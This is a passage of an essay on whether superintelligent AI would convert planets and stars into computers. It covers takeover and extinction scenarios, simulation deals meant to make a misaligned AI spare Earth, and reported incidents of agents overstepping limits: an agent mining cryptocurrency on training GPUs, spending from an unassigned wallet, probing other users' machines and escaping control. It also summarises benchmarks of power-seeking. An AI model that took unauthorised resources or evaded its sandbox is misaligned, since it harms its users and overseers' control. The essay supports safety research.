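| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth hasn't already killed everyone | 5% |

Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all living people dying on average. He calls these low-effort notes and counts an unwanted rewriting of someone's mind as a death. The estimates don't cover the planet's chance of survival. By his reasoning, it could be in more danger than its people, since preserving it takes more resources than keeping them alive elsewhere.

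A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Developers who could make an AI care about people properly would probably have prevented the takeover. If they only half succeeded, the reader expected the result to be crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" all day. This is a strong objection to relying on good engineering, but Christiano argues that some concern for people could arise by accident. That seems plausible to me, though an accident seems less likely to produce concern for people as they actually are, on the planet where they live.

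Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back instead of waiting for industry to kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that extinction needs a separate argument from disaster or permanent loss of control. People live in many different places and conditions, so the argument must explain why none of them would survive and adapt. Taking the whole planet apart would explain this, but only if the AI went that far and moved nobody off first.

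### Could people pay for their planet?

People who hope for trade with a superintelligence often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. For each country to have 30 hot dogs and 30 buns without trading, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

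The example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. If Freedonia could get more from Sylvania's land than the hot dogs are worth, and conquest were easy, it would do better to take the land. A superintelligence would make the same comparison between what people produce with their sunlight and what its own machines could produce with it. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. People keep many of the remaining horses because they like them. Being useful doesn't guarantee a good life either. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of chickens, which farmers have bred to grow so much breast meat that some can't walk.

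Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and later sell them to aliens who cared about us. That might save some people, in a sense, but the AI could do it without sparing the Earth.

A more elaborate proposal would protect the planet too. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines that humanity aligns AI and spreads through space. Our descendants then run many simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. If the simulated AI commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, our descendants give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, it gets at most a server to run on.

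A misaligned AI that really does take over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it has probability p of being in one, committing to spare the Earth gains it 10p planets on average and loses it 1 − p. If it values every planet equally, it should spare the Earth whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. It would still be free to take everything else. Matolcsi would give it ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, but at most two for running them as software, so the AI would have a reason to keep the planet itself.

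Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, had argued against a simpler hope, that a paperclip maximiser would leave us a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. He has three objections to a deal like Matolcsi's:

- Humanity may succeed in too few possible histories to make a worthwhile offer. If success is 75 lucky coin tosses away, it happens in only about one history in 4 × 10^22. Matolcsi replies that we should count from 200 years ago, when much more was still undecided.
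- The survivors wouldn't know what a particular AI wants. Matolcsi replies that they don't need to, because they can pay in planets, which nearly any AI could use.
- The survivors might prefer to keep the planets. Matolcsi says he would pay from his own share, and that it would take only a few people like him.

I find the last two replies convincing. Given the first, the proposal works only if humanity had a reasonable chance of solving the problem it failed to solve. The AI would also have to care about rewards outside its apparent world and think that whoever runs the simulation would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi quotes Soares as seeing no particular reason for the AI to expect that.

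Others suggest that an AI might spare people to show any alien superintelligences that it can be trusted. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared an AI that destroyed humanity to a billionaire who betrays the people who helped him and then has trouble finding business partners. Another replied that a superintelligence would see humans as a kind of rock, unable to negotiate. If the aliens saw us the same way, destroying us wouldn't harm the AI's reputation.

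### Several superintelligences

Rival superintelligences could make conversion harder for one another, which would weaken premise 5 of the strong claim. Because war wastes resources, they would have a reason to make a deal, but they may fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two of them want the same 100 planets, and a war would destroy 10. If both think the first has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 54 planets from fighting and the second expects 36. Both would do better to split the planets 60–40. But if each privately thinks it has a 60% chance, each expects 54, and no division of 100 planets can give both that many. Anthony DiGiovanni argues more generally, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that a strategy can be the best given what an agent knows and still end in a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

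Peace between the AIs wouldn't necessarily help the Earth. One of Soares's readers pointed out that the AIs could agree to divide the universe, including the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and leave people out of the negotiations. Another compared them to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while taking other people's land. People would be more likely to get into the deal if they had useful AI tools of their own, or if the AIs still needed something from them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, William MacAskill recommends paying AIs for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Such contracts would be most useful while people could still enforce them.

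Rivalry also makes it much harder to wait. Suppose two equal AIs both double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth. It ends up with a third of the total instead of half. An AI with no rivals would lose about one part in 120 billion from the same pause. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to spare the Earth, but each would need a way to check that the others complied.

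Competition can also push agents with satiable goals to expand. Suppose that, of ten superintelligences, nine want a few gigawatts each and one wants everything. Unless the nine stop it while it is small, it will outgrow them. Each of the nine then has a reason to gather matter for defence, even if it wants little else. Greenblatt expects fast industrial growth to go ahead if even some of the AIs want it, unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight those that want growth.

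Yudkowsky argues that companies will build ambitious AIs anyway. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer, but a fault in the test had kept that computer from starting. The model found another fault that let it control the test's machines, then started a new copy of the target with a command to reveal the answer. This shows how hard a model will work at a task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would want anything more once it had finished.

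### An AI that doesn't trust its own successor

Gans's economic model includes a restraint that would work even without rivals. In his "jungle" economy, where the strong take from the weak, people stand in order of strength from 0 to 1. An AI begins at 0 and can reach strength y by using up c(y) of its resources, after which it can take everything from everyone weaker. It chooses y to maximise

what people weaker than y hold − c(y)

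The AI keeps taking people's resources as long as the next person has more than it would use up in overpowering them. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and overpowering a fraction y of people uses up c(y) = ky². With k = 0.4, the AI takes from everyone and has 0.6 left. With k = 1, it stops after taking from half of them and has 0.25 left. It has to gain strength gradually, because each increase uses resources it has already taken.

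Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on specialised AIs. An AI designed to gain power would take all the metal, so a paperclip maker leaves it switched off. The paperclip maker can safely switch on a research AI, which has no power to take anything and would have the same reason not to switch on a power-seeking AI. On these assumptions, the AIs stay weak and get their resources through voluntary trade, so the paperclip maker leaves nobody worse off.

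Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could get round this by giving the new AI the goal of fetching resources for it. He thinks the new AI could never be sure that it had fetched enough or was no longer needed, so it would keep gathering power and using up metal. This is Bostrom's argument about endless checking, used here as a reason to think people would be safer. But a superintelligence might be much better than we are at controlling an AI it builds. People struggle to write down what they value, whereas a paperclip maker has a simple goal to pass on and might understand exactly how its successor works.

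Gans leaves open whether an AI could rewrite itself and keep its original goal. If it could, it would have no separate successor to fear and would again take whatever was worth the effort. His model also has only one AI that starts the process. If a rival were about to seize all the metal anyway, the paperclip maker would have nothing to lose by switching on a power-seeking AI. If people built a power-seeking AI themselves, the paperclip maker's caution wouldn't protect anybody.

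## Would an aligned superintelligence convert planets and stars?

An aligned superintelligence might also convert planets and stars, because some people would want it to. An aligned agent's goals match what humans want, or would want on reflection, and several philosophers think the best use for most of the universe is to run happy minds. *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith 2024) points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would be as deadly as a paperclip maximiser. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so an agent that cared only about total pleasure would have a reason to take us apart and use the atoms to build something that produced more. Premise 4 of the strong claim, that nothing in the agent's goals weighs heavily enough against conversion, could therefore be true even of an agent that got its morality from humans.

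An agent that followed most people's ordinary wishes would presumably keep people alive. It would still have to decide what to do with Jupiter and the few hundred billion stars in our galaxy besides the Sun.

### What do unused stars waste?

The best-known case for using the stars comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. Most starlight goes to waste, he observes, and an advanced civilisation could have used the energy to support people with good lives. He counts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. From Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, he takes a figure of 10^42 operations a second for what one star and a planet-sized computer could provide. He allows 10^17 operations a second for a human brain, a little above the range given earlier. Then

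minds per star = 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25

minds in the supercluster = 10^13 × 10^25 = 10^38

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

The estimate assumes conversion, because planet-sized computers have to be made from existing matter. Bostrom also gives a version without computers, in which an average star supports 10 billion flesh-and-blood people. In that version, each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 lives. So the argument for settling space doesn't depend on computronium, but computronium multiplies the number of lives by 10^15.

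Most of that gain comes from matter and light that bodies can't use. The Earth has about 7.5 × 10^14 kilograms for every person alive, nearly all of it rock deep underground. A computer with the same mass running 10^25 minds would need less than a kilogram for each. The energy saving is much smaller. Around a star like the Sun, each mind would get about 38 watts, while a human body runs on about 100, not counting the sunlight needed to grow its food.

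Bostrom thinks a utilitarian should put safety first, even though these numbers seem like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Astronomical waste*, an online encyclopedia entry, notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all. The stakes also grow if we count resources beyond the supercluster. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide as *Superintelligence 12*, gives Bostrom's later estimate for everything humanity might reach as at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 human lives.

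Bostrom argues that many people who aren't utilitarians should accept much of this, including those who care more about friendship or character than about pleasure. They need only think that an extra good life counts for about as much even when very many good lives already exist, and that lives in the distant future don't count for much less than lives now. If we owe things only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, lives that never begin are no loss to anybody. But people alive today might gain enormously from living long enough to use the stars, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

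### What would the minds be like?

A digital mind could differ from a human in more ways than lacking a body. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so with enough hardware a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It wouldn't need a house or fall ill, and its owner could copy it in moments.

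A digital mind might also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than equally intense pleasure. A designer could reverse that. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the designer's job is even easier. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people will take that example as a reason to doubt that satisfied wants are all that matters.

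*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* makes the fair complaint that the original paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first reason it gives for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous. This makes no difference when adding up total welfare, but it matters for whether one particular digital mind has a stronger claim to a kilogram of rock than one particular person.

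People who value only pleasure can go much further. *Science AMA series* (Bostrom, 2014), an online question session, describes how an AI might make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The AI would first make computronium, then run blissful minds on it, leaving out whatever pleasure doesn't require, which might include memory, the senses and language. It could also replace repeated calculations with a table of stored answers, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut would produce more pleasure per kilogram, provided it didn't accidentally remove the pleasure.

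Even an AI that converts planets might not convert each one thoroughly. *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell 2019) considers self-replicating robots that spread through space making pleasure. If each improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last, robots with endless new planets ahead do better by producing many mediocre experiences. If time is limited, they gain less from spreading further and should convert each planet more thoroughly.

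De Garis would also convert stars into computers, but he hoped they would run something very different. If intelligence is valuable in itself, a star-sized machine that made profound discoveries would be a triumph even if it felt nothing. To Shulman and Bostrom's sort of utilitarian, that machine would be valuable only as a tool. Hedonium would disappoint de Garis, because a pleasure circuit with no memory or language isn't intelligent.

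People also disagree about who should inherit the universe. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has to be recognisably human, with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor". Supporters of the second view expect a great future to have very different values from ours, and perhaps very different beings in charge. An AI aligned with the first group might turn down a project that the second group saw as the main reason to build the AI.

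### Do people want that much?

Ordinary human wants don't seem to require anything like a star. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people on Earth and beyond, with the Earth a natural paradise. If each person used a megawatt, about 400 times the present average, they would together use 10^17 watts, or about one part in four billion of the Sun's output. Most of these people would have to use that power away from the Earth because of the waste heat.

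*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, makes the same point through introspection. When its author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than we thought, the part of him that enjoys weekend parties is indifferent. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks how people could live well in a "solved world", where machines do all the practical work better than they can. He finds value in pleasure, absorbing experiences, games and shared traditions, none of which obviously needs a planet-sized computer. He also considers wants that can never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to have more than other people.

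Such wants could undo the argument. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but suspects that better technology will offer new things to buy. A person might pay for a larger mind, or for billions of years of experience, and it isn't clear that the benefit would level off. Very rich people soon satisfy the wants that do level off, so the rest of their money goes to whatever they still want more of, even if they want it only faintly.

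Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as hedonium or flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so they all choose copies. But if they all switched, each would get a million galaxies of the shared good instead of one galaxy of copies, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

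The agreement is hard to reach voluntarily, because each owner would like the others to switch while keeping their own galaxy for copies. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and having a government that can tax people to fund shared goods. Forethought doesn't dwell on what the example implies for conversion, but most of the galaxies could well end up as computers whether or not the million people cooperate. An AI that faithfully served selfish owners might convert as much matter as one that served utilitarians.

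### Reasons to leave a planet alone

People who reject conversion often object to what an agent would have to do to get the matter. Carlsmith thinks that being "nice" involves giving some weight to what other beings want, even when it seems pointless. He imagines a law-abiding group of humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Most of us would leave them alone. Nobody would be entitled to seize the gardens just because a utilitarian thought they could produce much more pleasure.

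An AI that respected boundaries in this way would leave inhabited planets alone unless the inhabitants agreed, however much good it could do with the rock. This seems to me—

though Carlsmith doesn't put it this way—a much better protection for the Earth than for Jupiter, which has no inhabitants to ask. Carlsmith admits that it is hard to say when something becomes "someone's", and mentions wild animals and their territory as a difficult case.

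Environmental ethics offers a reason to spare places that nobody owns or lives in. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before dying. Most people feel that this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to miss the animals and plants. Holmes Rolston, writing about the Solar System in the 1980s, argued that lifeless places can also deserve respect for what nature has made there. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some environmentalist views, settling other stars at all might be a catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. A milder view would protect Saturn's rings more strongly than one of thousands of similar asteroids, so an agent that held it could still use material from many asteroids.

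Another worry is that the computers might not be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be, but many philosophers doubt it. John Searle argued that a computer simulating a mind needn't have one, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. According to integrated information theory, one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs. If either view is right, someone who replaced humanity with 10^25 simulated minds per star would have replaced conscious beings with computers that have little or no consciousness.

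A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, might convert stars even while seriously doubting that the resulting minds would be conscious. If there is only a 1% chance that they are, a star still supports an expected 10^23 conscious minds, compared with 10 billion people. Others distrust this kind of expected-value reasoning because it accepts a 99% chance of a universe without conscious minds. Even someone who would take the bet should want to investigate first whether the minds would be conscious.

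If the minds are conscious, some might suffer. If one in a trillion had a terrible life, a single star running 10^25 minds would hold 10^13 in misery, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that as so many star systems slowly diverge from one another, some will almost certainly go badly wrong, even if each one is very unlikely to.

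How much this matters depends on how one weighs good against bad. A total utilitarian can accept some misery if there is enough happiness to outweigh it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe another view, on which good and bad things are added up separately and each additional one counts for less. If a single happy star system already achieves more than half of all possible good, a single miserable one does correspondingly great harm. On this view, one bad system among the 10^22 stars within reach would be enough to spoil the future, so settling a second galaxy would add little good and risk great harm.

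Finally, an agent that leaves a planet alone can still convert it later, but it can't undo a conversion. It could melt the computers down and make a ball of rock of the same size, but the fossils, the ice layers and any undiscovered microbes would be gone.

### One star in 200 billion

Many of these objections lose force if the agent sets something aside. Estimates of the number of stars in the Milky Way mostly range from 100 to 400 billion. Taking 200 billion, reserving the Solar System gives up

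1 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^−12

of them, or five trillionths. The table adds Bostrom's figure of 10^25 minds per star, and compares this reserve with a much larger one.

| Reserve | Share of what humanity could reach | Digital minds given up at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 1 star in 10^22 | 10^25 |
| The whole Milky Way | 1 galaxy in 20 billion | 2 × 10^36 |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that discovers that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do and sets about turning the universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He would be inclined to let it convert everything except the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. The AI could still convert a hundred billion other galaxies, so the result would be nearly as good in fractional terms. He thought this compromise was consistent with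 giving morality great weight.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to whether it is right. The choice might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but he doesn't see how someone who accepted that morality could call the reserve a small sacrifice.

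A total utilitarian with complete control would find Häggström's argument hard to answer. The Solar System could hold 10^25 digital minds or 10 billion people, and the existence of other stars doesn't change that comparison. Reserving the Solar System for people would be the better choice only if each person were worth more than 10^15 digital minds.

A total utilitarian *without* complete control has a good reason to accept the reserve as a way to win cooperation, even if it doesn't value the Solar System for its own sake. Suppose that settlement of the galaxy has a 90% chance of happening, and that promising to spare the Solar System would win over enough opponents to raise this to 91%. The expected number of stars settled would rise from 180 billion to 182 billion, while the promise would give up only one. Raising the probability by even five trillionths would be enough to make up for that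 star.

Moral uncertainty can lead to the same conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. The third option is about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as possible for ordinary humans, because 0.01% would be so much more than people have now. In the Milky Way alone, it would be 20 million stars. If the alternative is a coin toss over who gets everything, each side can expect only about half of what it wants. Someone who is half convinced by total utilitarianism faces the same choice when weighing their own moral views.

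Once the digital minds control 99.99% of everything, a total utilitarian among them still has the same reason as before to take the rest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. They also ask whether it is fair to design minds to consent to it. Most people would find it troubling if someone did this to children.

### Dividing the sky

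Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes how a reserve could result from a trade. People with common-sense values could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians the other galaxies. Both groups would then get a future close to the best they could imagine, even if one group was much smaller than the other. *Stratified Utopia* proposes a finer division, in which familiar ways of life stay near the Earth and stranger ones occupy shells further out, with something like hedonium in the most distant galaxies. It gives this outcome only about a 5% chance.

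The essay also considers dividing the future by time. Humans could have everything for a million years, and the utilitarians could have it afterwards. But our descendants would eventually have to give everything up, so the essay favors dividing space instead.

These trades work because one side cares about nearby places and the other about quantity. They work much less well when both sides want as much as possible. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters can still disagree about which experience is best, and each may see the other's hedonium as nearly worthless. Forethought expects them to gain little from trade, since probably no single use of a star would satisfy both. A reserve also doesn't help two groups that want the same planet, such as one that wants to abolish predation on Earth and one that wants to leave nature alone.

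Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals in her galaxies unless he gives her his. Forethought worries that threats like this could destroy much of the future's value if people carry out even a few. Distance makes honest deals difficult too. *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of Earl on Earth, who agrees to make hedonium if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. Earl may be unable to check that Andy is doing so, because from space a computer running copies of Earl may look just like one running something else.

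This assumes that people will have galaxies to trade. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, today's distribution of wealth carries over into permanent property rights in space, and some people buy other people's galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to treating that as an acceptable default, even though the poor in the scenario are rich by 2026 standards. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence, and finds it unimaginative to expect people to exchange shares in an AI company for galaxies. An aligned AI would need to be told who owns Jupiter before it could respect that ownership, and people currently have no agreed answer.

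### Waiting first

An aligned superintelligence could also leave the planets as they are while people work out what they want. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space to keep options open. By Bostrom's estimate of the trade-off between delay and risk, a utilitarian should accept a thousand-year pause if it lowers the risk of permanent failure by 0.0001 percentage points. The pause would also lose about 10^39 potential lives in the supercluster he considers, which will trouble anyone moved by absolute numbers. But the gain can be counted in good lives too, because a better chance of getting the future right means more of them.

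People might use the time to find out whether digital minds are conscious. If they are not, the value of a converted star could fall from 10^25 lives to none. People might still disagree about other questions. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that careful reflection could even increase disagreement, because small differences in people's starting points or in how they choose to reflect can lead to very different conclusions.

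A pause would have to apply to everyone. *How to make the future better* warns that the first country or company to seize the Solar System's resources could have a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow all its rivals without a war. An aligned superintelligence strong enough to enforce the pause would solve that problem, provided people trusted it with so much power.

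Delaying the conversion of planets and stars is hardest to justify to people who expect to die before the delay ends. On the view that morality concerns only people who will exist whatever we choose, they have the strongest claim to a quick start. But they mainly need medicine that keeps them alive, and an aligned superintelligence could probably develop it with computers far smaller than a planet.

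## What do present AI systems and searches of the sky show?

No superintelligence exists on Earth yet, so evidence about what one would do with a planet has to be indirect. A few of today's AI agents have used computers or money that nobody had offered them, though on a tiny scale. If superintelligences elsewhere have converted stars into computers, astronomers should be able to detect the heat.

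### Agents that helped themselves

The most striking case comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, where a team was using reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME to write software and run programs. Early one morning, a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used graphics processors assigned to the project to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

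The developers describe these events as "instrumental side effects" of the training. The mining looks a little like Omohundro's chess robot robbing a bank, since money is useful for almost anything. But the robot robs the bank to buy chess books, whereas the developers mention no purchase that ROME's mining was meant to fund, and the mining used processors that the training needed.

Imitation could also explain the mining. Criminals who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and the internet text used to train models includes many descriptions of this. Given a command line and powerful processors, ROME might have continued this pattern. The mining could also have been a quirk of training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever an agent did in a successful episode, including actions that had nothing to do with the success. To tell these explanations apart,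 we would want to know where the coins were going and whether ROME mined less when money was no use to it, but the published account of the incident covers neither.

OpenAI has disclosed a case with a clearer purpose, one of 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving that it had published by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In a test on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. Its written reasoning included doubt about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". The payment was goal-driven in the ordinary sense that it served the task. Nothing in the account suggests that the model tried to get more than the task required.

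In another incident, reported by OpenAI, an agent built to work alone for long periods noticed that a computing resource was missing. It then connected to other running machines that belonged to the same user, and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this behavior and rated it low severity. The agent may have been looking for a replacement or only for the missing resource, so it is hard to say whether it was trying to get more computing power.

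Mowshowitz links this model's misbehaviour to its training. OpenAI had trained it not to give up, and it was just as persistent in trying to get past the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off environment it was supposed to stay in. In a much more serious event in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests a related cause: an automated grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it, and the agent then cheats more often.

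If Mowshowitz and Bengio are right, training gave these agents a habit of getting past obstacles, and they didn't infer from a final goal that they needed more resources. In a much more capable system, such a habit could be just as dangerous during a task. But it gives less reason to expect the agent to keep gathering resources after the task is finished, which many versions of the strong claim require.

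We can't tell from these cases how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, so the company can leave incidents out. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six incidents disclosed under the scheme. They include agents using a software store as a message board and a model writing notes telling itself to feel no "obligation to be subservient", but no agent took extra computing power in any of the six. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 24 incidents from public sources, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That share is probably due more to how much Anthropic publishes than to how badly its models behave.

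### Testing for instrumental goals

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, because researchers can count the times when nothing happened. Yufei He and colleagues introduced one of the first, InstrumentalEval, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It has 76 tasks, and another AI judges whether a model's answers show signs of instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself or deceiving people. None of its six categories is specifically about acquiring computing power, though hacking and self-copying are closely related.

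Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this test to study how training changes a model. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers had released versions from many stages of training. If reinforcement learning teaches models to seek whatever helps them succeed, one might expect the rate to rise as training goes on.

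| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting value. The rewards came from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and long practice at these may have made the model stick more closely to the task. The rate for a larger version of the model also started at 36% and ended at 22%. But the exact figures depend on the judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200, when the rate was highest.

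They also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) gave the same test to Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The rate was 82% with a short addition to the prompt that encouraged instrumental behaviour, and 3% with one that discouraged it. A model whose answers change that much is probably following cues in the prompt. This is reassuring if the developers write the prompt, but much less so if someone else does.

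A model may behave differently when it has real tools than when it writes about a scenario. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive jobs under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond what the job needed, such as hoarding resources or giving itself extra permissions. It flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%.

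Acquiring resources was rarer still, with an average score of 0.87% before any correction. The judge could detect power-seeking, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power. Threatening to switch the model off if it failed too many jobs didn't raise the overall rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it.

Power-seeking was more common in longer jobs. Models showed it 8.7% of the time when a job took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% when they finished within five. Some of this was confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, could see the names of later jobs and sometimes started on them before being asked. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate because it gave up on hard jobs early. An agent that abandons a job after five turns will not take over a data centre to finish it, but it is also a poor choice for hard problems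 such as finding a cure for cancer.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) contains the test that comes closest to computronium. Two of its seven tasks test whether an agent will take computing resources without permission. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In the other, it has to start a training job before a deadline, and it can use an account it wasn't assigned, which has a larger share of the processors. Other tasks let the agent avoid shutdown or override a maintenance pause.

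Each task came in eight versions, and ten models tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions matter more here than the total, because they bear on *why* the agents did it:

| Version of the task | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
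|---|---|
| Forbidden, with a permitted way to finish | 2% |
| Forbidden, with no permitted way to finish | 18% |
| Allowed and useful | 8% |
| Allowed but useless | 0.5% |

Imitation or random error would not obviously produce this pattern. The agents took the shortcut mostly when it would help them finish, and almost never when it wouldn't help, even if the rules allowed it. They usually tried the official route first. Telling them the task was critically important made no difference.

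This is some of the best evidence that current AI systems do what the weak claim predicts, and also evidence that they take very little. In one run, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 had reduced its cloud costs as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It broke the rules by moving 500 credits from another team, but then it stopped, as an agent with a satiable goal would. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against the user.

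The tests give an agent little reason to build up a reserve, because the tasks are short and a resource is useful only for the task at hand. The models may also have guessed, without writing it down, that they were being tested. The results may already be dated, since OpenAI had replaced the models in these studies with GPT-6 Astra by October 2026. Nobody has tested a system that could take a planet, so a low rate among systems that can only take cloud credits is weak evidence about premise 4 of the strong claim, that nothing in the agent's goals would hold it back.

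### Building without an AI that wants it

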